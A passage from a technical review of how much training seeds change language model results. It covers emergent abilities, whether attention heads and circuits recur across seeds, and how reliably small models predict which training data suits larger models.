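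This means that both sides in the debate over emergence are partly right. A model does need some minimum capacity, but the size at which a single run first succeeds can be much larger than that minimum. Someone trying to find the minimum with a few runs will probably overestimate it. At a size where 10% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail 73% of the time. (A later section works out how many runs are needed to find a rare outcome.)

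All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters either. When Zhao and colleagues scored addition with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, the runs still formed two clusters. This is good evidence that the runs differ in what they learned, not merely in whether they narrowly passed or failed a strict test.

The runs in different clusters may also work differently inside, but this is less certain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, write that such clusters correspond to different loss basins and different internal mechanisms. But their evidence for separate basins comes from work on models that learned different shortcuts, not from models near the size where an ability emerges. The connection is plausible, and researchers could test it on the addition models. Biderman and colleagues also note that averaging over seeds treats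 the differences between them as noise. When half the runs have learned one rule and half another, those differences may be what a researcher most needs to explain.

### Clusters that appear only in the larger model

In the addition task, larger models succeed more reliably. Size had a different effect when Zhao and colleagues returned to the question task with 80 seeds per size. They trained on data in which 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule. Models with three layers formed a single cluster around 70% on the out-of-distribution test, and few runs reached 100%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

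According to Zhao and colleagues, the three-layer models lacked the capacity to learn either rule systematically. The six-layer models could learn either one, so models trained from different seeds could learn different rules. The spread between seeds grew with size because each larger model followed its rule more consistently.

As with the late fall in the smaller PolyPythias models, training more seeds at one size would not reveal what happens at another. The 80 three-layer scores give no sign that some larger models get every question wrong. If 70% of the larger runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, the two sizes would even have had the same average but different distributions over seeds, with hardly any large run behaving like a typical small one.

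### Repeated runs of larger language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so to get repeated runs of larger models, Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each data mixture.

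All 80 models of a given size share most of their pretrained weights, much as the 100 BERTs did. The experiment therefore measures how differently one pretrained model can relearn something, not how much 80 full training runs would differ.

The smaller model's results depended strongly on how much of the mixture consisted of MMLU questions:

| Share of MMLU questions in training | Results of the 0.5-billion-parameter model over 80 seeds |
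|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model scoring near 0% was not producing valid answers. The 10% threshold mainly separates runs that learned to answer with one of the four options from runs that didn't. Only scores clearly above 25% indicate that a model had also recovered some of its knowledge. Success on this task therefore requires much less than success on the addition task.

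With the same 10% share of MMLU data, all 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or above. Runs of this larger model also formed two clusters, but at lower shares. So whether the seed matters at a given size depends on the data, and a comparison at a single mixture could make larger models look either more stable than smaller ones or equally stable.

Size may not be the only cause of the difference at 10%. The larger model made five passes through its training data and the smaller one made two, so the larger model had more opportunity to relearn the format. Two passes through data with over 20% MMLU questions were enough for every small run to succeed, which suggests that more exposure alone makes success more reliable. Separating this effect from that of size would require training both models for the same number of passes.

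The researchers again checked that the clusters were not a result of scoring. At 10% MMLU data, the smaller model's loss on MMLU also had more than one peak across seeds, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Among the poorly performing models trained with 5% MMLU data, loss showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. But the models' loss on their training text had a single smooth, nearly symmetrical peak.

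Judged by training loss alone, all 80 runs of the smaller model looked ordinary. Closely matching losses therefore don't justify a narrow baseline for variation between seeds on a test where some of those runs can't give a valid answer.

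## Whether different seeds build the same attention heads and circuits

Runs that behave alike may still compute their answers differently. This matters to researchers who study a small model's inner workings to explain a large one, because an explanation of one run may not fit even another run that differs only in its seed. Such explanations often describe a circuit, a small set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Measuring how much circuits vary between seeds requires a way to decide when two runs have the same circuit.

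### Five senses of "the same circuit"

Researchers can't compare attention heads from different runs by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Each layer of a transformer contains several heads that work side by side, and exchanging the third and fifth, along with all their weights, gives a model with exactly the same outputs. A finding about the third head in layer 4 of one run therefore implies nothing about the third head in layer 4 of another.

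Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in two models can correspond:

| Axis | What the two circuits have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | Both copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token |
| Position | They lie in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Both lie about halfway through the network |
| Development | They form at about the same point in training | Both form after about 2 billion tokens |
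| Relations | They connect to other components in the same way | Both depend on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token |
| Configuration | Their weights or internal vectors have a similar geometry | The weights of both lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement, so two circuits that do different jobs are not the same, however similar their timing or position. Circuits with the same function can still agree or differ on the other axes. Claiming that a mechanism transfers from a small model to a large one is therefore incomplete without specifying the axis.

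### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads, in nine of the PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes. Each head's score was the average share of attention that tokens give to their predecessors:

score = (A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)) / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the head would score 0.8. Trott then followed the score of the best head in each run over 16 checkpoints.

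The best score rose at around step 1,000 in every run, and a single curve fitted to all 36 runs as a function of training step alone had an R² of 0.95. But a shared rise can produce an R² this high by itself, as with the PolyPythias learning curves.

By the stricter test of the seed baseline, the curves differed more between sizes than between seeds at every size. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Trott also mapped the runs so that those with similar curves lie close together, then divided each size's average distance to the centres of the other sizes by the average distance of its own seeds from their centre. The ratio was 11.4 at 14M, 3.4 at 70M, 2.4 at 160M and 4.0 at 410M, which makes 14M by far the most distinct. The heads appear at roughly the same time in all sizes, but the exact course of their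 development depends on size.

In larger models, the best head's score rose earlier and more steeply and reached a higher peak. This may be partly because larger models have more heads to pick from. The 410M model has four times as many layers as the 14M model, and when scores vary, the highest score tends to be higher in a larger set. Comparing equal-sized random samples of heads from each model would show how much of the trend remains.

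In the 14M models, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended only somewhat to be in the middle layers. Trott suggests that training may have two typical outcomes here, as in the tasks where scores form two clusters.

Trott measured where these heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. A head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use, so the experiment doesn't test whether heads in different seeds serve the same function.

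### Matching every head in a layer

Previous-token heads are among the most likely to recur across seeds, because nearly every language model can benefit from knowing the previous token. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well all heads recur, using 1,210 training runs. They trained 24 small architectures, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, using 50 seeds each, and two versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, using five seeds each.

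To score a head in one run, which they call the anchor, they took four steps:

1. Give the anchor and a second run the same prompt. Each head produces an attention matrix, in which row i shows how token i divides its attention between itself and earlier tokens. Calculate the cosine similarity between the anchor head's matrix and that of one head in the same layer of the second run. This is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
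2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the second run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with every other run, and average the highest values.

If a head's best matches in three other runs have similarities of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.78, its stability score is 0.78. Because the method searches the whole layer, the arbitrary order of the heads doesn't matter.

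In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The other deep architectures also had their least stable layer near the middle. In the later layers, removing an unstable head tended to harm predictions more than removing a stable one, although Bali and colleagues describe these correlations as small and noisy.

Bali and colleagues also trained matching sets of models with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weight decay made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models but had little effect in ordinary models with 2 or 4 layers, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text. They suspect that unchecked growth of the weights causes some of the instability, since layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less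 stable. This correlation was negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers. The eight 2-layer architectures provide much weaker evidence, because a correlation across two layers can only be +1 or −1.

How much heads vary between seeds therefore depends on a setting that barely affects loss. A seed baseline measured for heads with one optimizer may not hold for another optimizer, even at the same model size.

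### How high unrelated heads would score

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score, which is well above zero for two reasons.

Attention matrices overlap even when the heads behave differently. The first token can attend only to itself, for example, so the first row is the same in every head. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

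√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n).

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, and took this to mean that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. But the score for these two heads also falls, from 0.68 for 5 tokens to 0.30 for 50, although neither head changes its behaviour.

Picking the best match then raises the score further. Suppose an anchor head's similarity to unrelated heads is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of 8 unrelated heads will score 0.61 on average, and the best of 16 will score 0.67. Averaging over dozens of other runs makes these figures more precise but doesn't lower them, because step 3 picks the maximum before step 4 averages.

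Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. The gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8. Having more candidate heads to match could produce this difference by itself, since it raises low scores more than scores already near 1. The gap was also wider in deeper models, but the lowest score among twelve layers tends to be lower than the lowest among two even if depth has no effect on stability.

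The score of 1.0 in layer 1 also needs a baseline. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinct. If all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, any of them will match any head in the same layer of another run. The dip may partly reflect how varied the heads in a layer are rather than how reliably training reproduces each one. A useful control would compare each head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads in its own layer. If the two matches are equally good, there is no evidence that the other run has a counterpart to that head.

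But chance can't explain all of the matching. When Bali and colleagues allowed a head to match any head in any layer, most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth. Scores rose only slightly, whereas in the invented example above, going from 8 unrelated candidates to 64 would raise the best match from 0.61 to about 0.75. So attention patterns typical of a given depth recur across seeds, whether or not individual heads have exact counterparts.

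### How many heads carry an answer

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many heads each model needs for a particular job, without matching heads between models. It uses OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which share a training recipe and differ from one another only in seed.

The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Each test used two prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, so the correct answer was "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with their outputs from the second prompt. If the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, those heads had carried that answer.

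They repeated this on 2,048 pairs of prompts to get a success rate for each set of heads. The circuit size at a threshold of 0.95 is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more than 95% of the time. A quick search could miss the smallest set, so they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects in each model.

| Model | Heads needed at a threshold of 0.9 | Heads needed at a threshold of 0.95 |
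|---|---|---|
| Five models that differ only in seed | 2 in every model | 2 or 3, depending on the seed |
| GPT-2 small | 3 | at least 3 |

All six models solved between 98.9% and 99.8% of the prompts. Circuit size also changed during training. In one of the seed models, the circuit size at the 0.95 threshold went from two heads to three and back during the last 250,000 of 400,000 steps, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

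Much of this variation comes from the 95% threshold. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.3% of the time in one model and 94.8% in another, the first has a circuit size of two and the second needs a third head, although the two pairs work almost equally well. In each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs succeeds more than 90% of the time. The seeds therefore look alike at a threshold of 90% but differ at 95%, which only some of these pairs reach.

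The success rate of the best pair would make a better seed baseline than circuit size because it changes gradually and has a meaningful standard deviation, but it would still depend on the prompts. The rates are exact for the 2,048 pairs that He and colleagues used, but a rate of 95% has a standard error of about 0.5 points across fresh samples of that size. Sampling error is a bigger problem with many candidate sets, since one may pass by luck. Using raw success rates on 100 prompts, the researchers wrongly concluded 38% of the time that some set exceeded a threshold half a point above the best set's actual rate. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time.

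The extra head in GPT-2 small is only weak evidence that its different training recipe matters. If the recipe made no difference and one of the six models needed a third head, there would be a one in six chance that it was GPT-2 small. The count also covers only heads acting at the last token, so two models with the same circuit size could still process the earlier part of the sentence differently.

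### Variation from the method of finding circuits

Researchers can test every subset of 14 heads, but not every subset of a network's connections. They therefore use search algorithms, which add their own variation. One, ACDC, goes through a model's connections and removes those that have little effect on its answers.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The input tokens were drawn from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and each extraction was repeated three times. Circuits from different bands contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions on the same model and band. The differences between bands therefore don't by themselves show that a model handles rare and common tokens differently.

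Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences mattered. Connections found for only one band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. So the circuits looked different but did the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

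The overlap between repeated ACDC extractions from a single seed gives a baseline for comparing circuits between seeds. Suppose circuits from two seeds share 60% of their connections once their heads are matched. If two extractions from a single seed overlap by 95%, the seeds probably differ, but if the extractions overlap by only 62%, nearly all of the apparent difference could come from ACDC.

### Two algorithms for tracking state

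Models can differ in the algorithm they learn, not just in which heads they use. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two algorithms.

The first resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It works because the grouping of the steps doesn't affect the final order, as long as they stay in sequence. Eight swaps need only three rounds, becoming four combined moves, then two, then one. This suits a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers.

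The second algorithm begins with parity, meaning whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Three objects A, B and C have six possible orders. Starting from ABC, an even number of swaps can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number only to ACB, BAC or CBA. Parity therefore rules out half the orders, and the model then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

Models that learned the first algorithm tended to generalize better and learn faster. The researchers could push models towards either algorithm by first training them on a task that encouraged or discouraged using parity.

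If models of the same size learn either algorithm depending on the seed, the useful baseline is the share of runs that learn each one, as with the two rules for forming questions. Without that baseline, a researcher who compares one small run with one large run could mistake a chance difference for an effect of size.

### Circuits at different model sizes

The best-known evidence that circuits transfer between sizes came from one training run per model size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for several tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that did a particular job sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithms and types of components were also often the same across sizes, and appeared after similar numbers of training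 tokens. Larger models used more components for the same algorithms.

Using one run per size is less of a problem when the runs agree. If each run had an independent 50% chance of learning one of two algorithms, five runs at five sizes would all learn the same algorithm only about 6% of the time. Agreement across sizes is therefore indirect evidence of agreement across seeds. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either size or seed could have caused it.

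He and colleagues found that circuit size differs among three Qwen2.5 models that recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 0.9 threshold, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion each need three. This doesn't show that model size affects the number of heads, because there is only one training run of each size, and circuits in the GPT-2 models differed by one head between seeds at the stricter threshold.

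*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a method for comparing two models' algorithms without first describing them. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They check whether a model's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the two resemblances can't be told apart and 0 if the model's own variants are always closer.

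On the same name-completion task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could interpret the 160M Pythia model in place of the 2.8B one for this task. These scores compare models of different sizes, not seeds of one size. Two 160M seeds might score 0.9 or 0.5, which someone could test with the PolyPythias runs. Scores of about 0.5 would suggest that the method is also sensitive to differences unrelated to the algorithm.

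### Whether seeds differ only by a rotation

Some of the apparent differences between seeds may come from the coordinates in which models store information. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The same coordinate can mean different things in different runs. Suppose one run marks plural words along the first coordinate and the past tense along the second, while another marks plurals along the second and the past tense along the first, in the negative direction. The second run's vectors are the first run's rotated by 90 degrees. If its layers read and write in the rotated coordinates, the two models can do exactly the same computation. But a tool that detects plurals from the first coordinate will fail on the second run until someone rotates the vectors back.

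McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that this accounts for most of the difference between seeds. McCann tested nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and several seeds of a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. The tests used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its explained variance is 1 if it reconstructs every vector perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average vector.

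An autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed scored below 0 on the other seeds in all but the earliest layers. McCann then ran the same text through both models and found the single rotation that brought the second model's vectors closest to the first's. After this rotation, the autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream varied much less between seeds than the attention heads did, using a similarity measure that rotations don't affect. This fits the idea that different seeds represent the same content in different coordinates, although the measures for heads and for the stream have different scales.

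The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This shows only that the two runs' coordinates are unrelated, because the best-fitting rotation between two independent sets of random vectors would also look random. McCann, however, takes the result as further support.

Good reconstruction is also a weak test of whether two models have learned the same features. In the bracket model, McCann gave the autoencoder random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as the real ones. The autoencoder explained 94 to 98% of their variance, close to the 97.6 to 99.0% it achieved on real vectors from other seeds after rotation. Lining up the directions in which the vectors vary most may therefore be enough for a high score, even if the individual features don't match.

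A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one seed and in another was below 0.08 without the rotation and, depending on the layer, between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. Even at 0.44, a feature's activity in one model accounts for only about 19% of its variance in the other. What the rotation leaves unexplained therefore seems large, although McCann describes it as a small residual.

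Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and compared the directions in their dictionaries without rotating anything. The average similarity between each direction and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If the seeds' coordinates were randomly rotated, the dictionary directions should be rotated too, and a direction's best match among about 4,000 random ones in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and moved little during training, in which case the dictionaries would match whether or not the language models were similar.

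The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its own training seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data and changed only the autoencoder's seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Rotation of the language model can't explain this, because the language model was the same each time. If separate autoencoders find different features in two language-model seeds, some or all of the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders. McCann's test of feature activity avoids this problem by using one autoencoder for both models.

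A rotation also can't explain the low similarity of heads in the middle layers or the different circuit sizes. If the residual stream is rotated and every weight that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match, each head still attends to exactly the same tokens, and removing or replacing that head still has exactly the same effect on the answer. The rotation argument is useful for transferring autoencoders and other tools that depend on particular coordinates.

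McCann's bracket models show such a difference. McCann aligned four seeds with a fifth as closely as possible, then measured how much replacing each of ten components with its average output changed the model's output. The effects in the fifth seed correlated with those in the other four at 0.69, 0.63, 0.54 and 0.52. With ten components, a correlation below about 0.63 is compatible with no relationship. Although all of these models solve the bracket task almost perfectly, the components that matter most in one are a poor guide to those that matter most in another.

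## Choosing training data with small models as a test of prediction across sizes

Developers use small models to predict which of two data sets will produce the better large model. The prediction is correct if the same data set is better at both sizes, even if the small and large models don't share a circuit. Researchers have checked hundreds of these predictions against larger models, so we can measure how often they fail and ask how many of the failures come from seed noise.

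### Three hundred comparisons

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 data sets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 runs. The data sets included well-known collections of web text, filtered versions of them, and mixtures. They completed all three runs for each data set at the largest size, but for smaller models they capped the second and third runs at a quarter of the computation of a full 1B run. Their main score was the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

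Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of data sets that the small and large models rank the same way. Suppose data sets A, B and C score 40, 42 and 45 in large models and 31, 30 and 34 in small ones. The small models reverse A and B but place C above both, so decision accuracy is two out of three. Guessing would give 50% on average. In DataDecide, 25 data sets form 300 pairs, and the better data set in each pair is the one with the higher average over its three 1B runs.

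Rankings from 150M models were right for about 80% of pairs and wrong for the other 60 or so. A 150M run takes about 2% of the computation of a 1B run. Decision accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation, and a partly trained larger model predicted about as well as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same computation.

The computation needed to predict the ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, small models predicted the ranking well with 100,000 times less computation than the large models used. HellaSwag required far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only predictions from partly trained 1B models were better than guessing.

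Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend over several model sizes, and none gave better decisions than ranking data sets at one size with the same computation. Extrapolation could in principle do better because it might reveal that a weaker data set is catching up as models grow.

The 80% figure depends on which data sets were compared. Very different collections are easy to rank, but two settings of the same filter may be almost equal, so a developer choosing between close candidates should expect a figure below 80%. The 300 pairs are also far from independent, because each data set appears in 24 of them.

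### How often seeds reverse a ranking

Suppose one data set is truly better than another by 1 point, and a developer trains one model on each. If the seed spread is 0.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The worse data set scores higher when chance moves this difference by more than 1 point in the wrong direction, which is 1.41 standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, this happens about 8% of the time. If the seed spread is 2 points, the standard deviation is 2.83, and the ranking is wrong about 36% of the time.

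Both values are realistic. A year before DataDecide, Madaan and colleagues measured the seed spread on 13 benchmarks with their ten 7B models, each trained on 210 billion tokens. The last column of the table below shows the results of the calculation above for some of their figures.

| Benchmark | Number of questions | Seed spread | Wrong rankings for a true difference of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
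| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 points | 37% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 points | 26% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 points | 19% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 0.45 points | 6% |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 points | 4% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 points | under 0.1% |

These models all received the data in the same order, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

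*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) trained its baseline five times and found similar seed spreads, from 0.18 to 0.55 points on six benchmarks. Its data selection method raised scores by 1.4 to 8.1 points, and seed noise of that size would almost never reverse such gains.

In DataDecide, the standard deviation between 1B runs with different seeds was as high as 2 points for some data sets on most benchmarks. But these are the highest of many estimates, each from only three runs. If the true standard deviation were 1 point for all 25 data sets, the largest of 25 such estimates would typically be about 1.9 points. The usual standard deviation is therefore probably well below 2 points.

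Seed noise lowers decision accuracy even when the true order is the same at both sizes. Suppose the true difference between the two data sets is 1 point at both sizes. As in DataDecide, the developer trains one small model on each data set and compares their ranking with the ranking from the average of three large models trained on each. The two rankings agree 92% of the time if the seed spread is 0.5 points at both sizes, but only 56% of the time if it is 2 points.

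Seed noise alone would reduce decision accuracy to DataDecide's 80% if the seed spread were about 0.6 times the standard deviation between data sets, assuming that the data sets' true scores follow a bell curve and are the same at both sizes. An average over ten benchmarks probably varies less than that between seeds, in which case some of the 60 errors reflect real changes in order. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends for two data sets cross as models grew, but found it difficult to tell true crossings from noise.

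### The signal-to-noise ratio of a benchmark

In the 150M models, Magnusson and colleagues compared the average seed spread with the standard deviation between the data sets' mean scores to explain why some benchmarks gave better predictions than others. MMLU gave good predictions because its scores varied little between seeds, and ARC Easy did because its scores for different data sets were far apart.

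Heineman and colleagues turned this comparison into a single number, using the DataDecide models:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

The highest and lowest scores come from the best and worst data sets at one model size. At 300 million parameters, for example, CommonsenseQA had a signal of 0.056 and noise of 0.01, a ratio of about 6. MMLU had almost the same signal, 0.054, but noise of only 0.004, a ratio of about 14. When the researchers repeatedly picked one of the last five checkpoints at random, decision accuracy was higher and steadier on benchmarks with higher ratios.

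Heineman and colleagues then used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the 1B rankings. The ratio of signal to noise was a good predictor of a benchmark's decision accuracy, with an R² of 0.63 (an appendix gives 0.57), but neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because they tried more than twenty definitions of signal and kept the one that best matched decision accuracy on these same benchmarks. The choice doesn't seem to matter much, though, since defining signal as the standard deviation between models divided by the average score worked almost as well.

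Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had a wider spread between seeds. The R² was 0.82 for the spread among ten 1B models with different starting weights and 0.86 for the spread among ten with different data orders.

Checkpoint noise can correlate strongly with seed spread and still differ from it in size, so calculating an error rate requires the seed spread itself. If seed spread were always three times checkpoint noise, R² would be 1. A developer who measured checkpoint noise of 0.5 points and used it as the seed spread would then expect to misrank a 1-point difference 8% of the time, when the true rate was 32%.

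The definition of signal also matters. Madaan and colleagues had earlier used the average score of their ten models as the signal and divided it by the standard deviation. MMLU in its standard format had a ratio of 52, even though the models were only guessing. This ratio can be high even when every training data set gives the same score, so it can't show whether a benchmark distinguishes between data sets.

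Heineman and colleagues' result is the closest to a direct test of the claim that differences smaller than the noise in small models do not transfer to larger ones. It supports the claim in practice, since the measured order of data sets with such small differences is a poor guide to their order in larger models. But it doesn't show that the true order changes with model size, because noisy scores would produce the same failures even if the order stayed the same.

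### Better measurements of the same small models

One way to separate these possibilities is to measure the same small models more precisely. If the true order differed between sizes, more precise scores should not improve the prediction much.

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. A finer measure is bits per byte, which shows how improbable a model finds the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

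If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, the result is 4/4 = 1 bit per byte, and lower values are better. Unlike accuracy, this measure changes even when a small model is still far from answering correctly. Heineman and colleagues compared the two kinds of score when predicting 1B rankings from 150M models:

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with the usual score | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
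|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 74% | 96% |
| PIQA | 73% | 73% |

On Minerva MATH, the probabilities from 150M models ranked nine pairs in ten correctly, so they captured a difference that transfers to larger models. That difference was not visible in the usual score, and a developer relying on that score might have concluded that 150M models are useless for choosing mathematical training data.

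However, Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy with the same measure for both model sizes, so the second column concerns the large models' probabilities, not their accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues still ranked the large models by accuracy but scored the small models by the average probability of the correct answer. On two programming benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance, and it passed 80% only when they ranked the large models by probability too. In mathematics, then, the small models could predict which data would make correct solutions more probable in a large model, but not which data would lead it to solve more problems.

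With probabilities, decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two programming benchmarks also exceeded 80% using only 0.01% of the large model's computation, roughly what it takes to train one of DataDecide's 10-million-parameter models. The total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, often worked just as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how much text on the subject a model was trained on. If so, a tiny model can identify the better data set without having any of the ability that the benchmark tests, and data sets can rank the same way at both sizes for different reasons.

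Heineman and colleagues also tried to improve the measurements by averaging scores over the last few checkpoints at both model sizes. This raised decision accuracy for a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. For most single benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, and for a few it fell slightly.

They also ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept only the 16 with the highest ratios, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points even though the test had fewer questions. Many of the subjects with low ratios had faulty answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

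### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

More seeds and better scores don't help if the ranking holds only for one training procedure. DataDecide used the same settings for every data set at a given size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that developers tune a large model's settings to the data they have chosen. The researchers trained 125M-parameter models on a collection of web text called DCLM and on a version with more repetitive documents removed. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

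They explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on test text by about

−η × a + (η²/2) × b,

where a measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Suppose one data set has a = 3 and b = 4, and another has a = 2 and b = 1. With η = 0.2, the first lowers the loss by 0.52 and the second by 0.38. With η = 1, the first lowers it by 1.0 and the second by 1.5, so the order reverses.

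Running more seeds at one learning rate would not reveal the reversal. This is an example of Bethard's objection to relying on runs that differ only in seed.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 data sets, tuning the large models separately for each one. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small models and a 774M model was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three small models.

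Part of this improvement may come from lower seed noise. Wang and colleagues found that results varied much less between seeds at very low learning rates, because the weights move less from their starting values. A fair test of their explanation would compare low-rate runs with standard-rate runs averaged over enough seeds to match the low-rate noise. They acknowledge that, at low rates, the ranking depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. This ranking may work less well for abilities that a model acquires only after long training.

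They also measured how much a wrong choice of data raises the large model's loss, which decision accuracy does not capture. Misranking two nearly equal data sets has little effect, but relying on the few data sets that rank highest for a small model trained at a standard learning rate could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. That is about thirty times the spread in loss between seeds that *Pre-training under infinite compute* found at 300 million parameters.

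### Orders that change with model size

Sometimes the better choice for a small model really is worse for a larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a small data set during training. For text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower average loss than 24 in a 35M model, but in an 80M model 24 repetitions were better by 0.139. This gap is large compared with the seed spreads in loss mentioned above, although heavy repetition might make runs less stable. A plausible cause is that larger models memorise repeated text sooner. In the 80M model, 24 repetitions beat 16 by only 0.008, a difference that new seeds could easily reverse.

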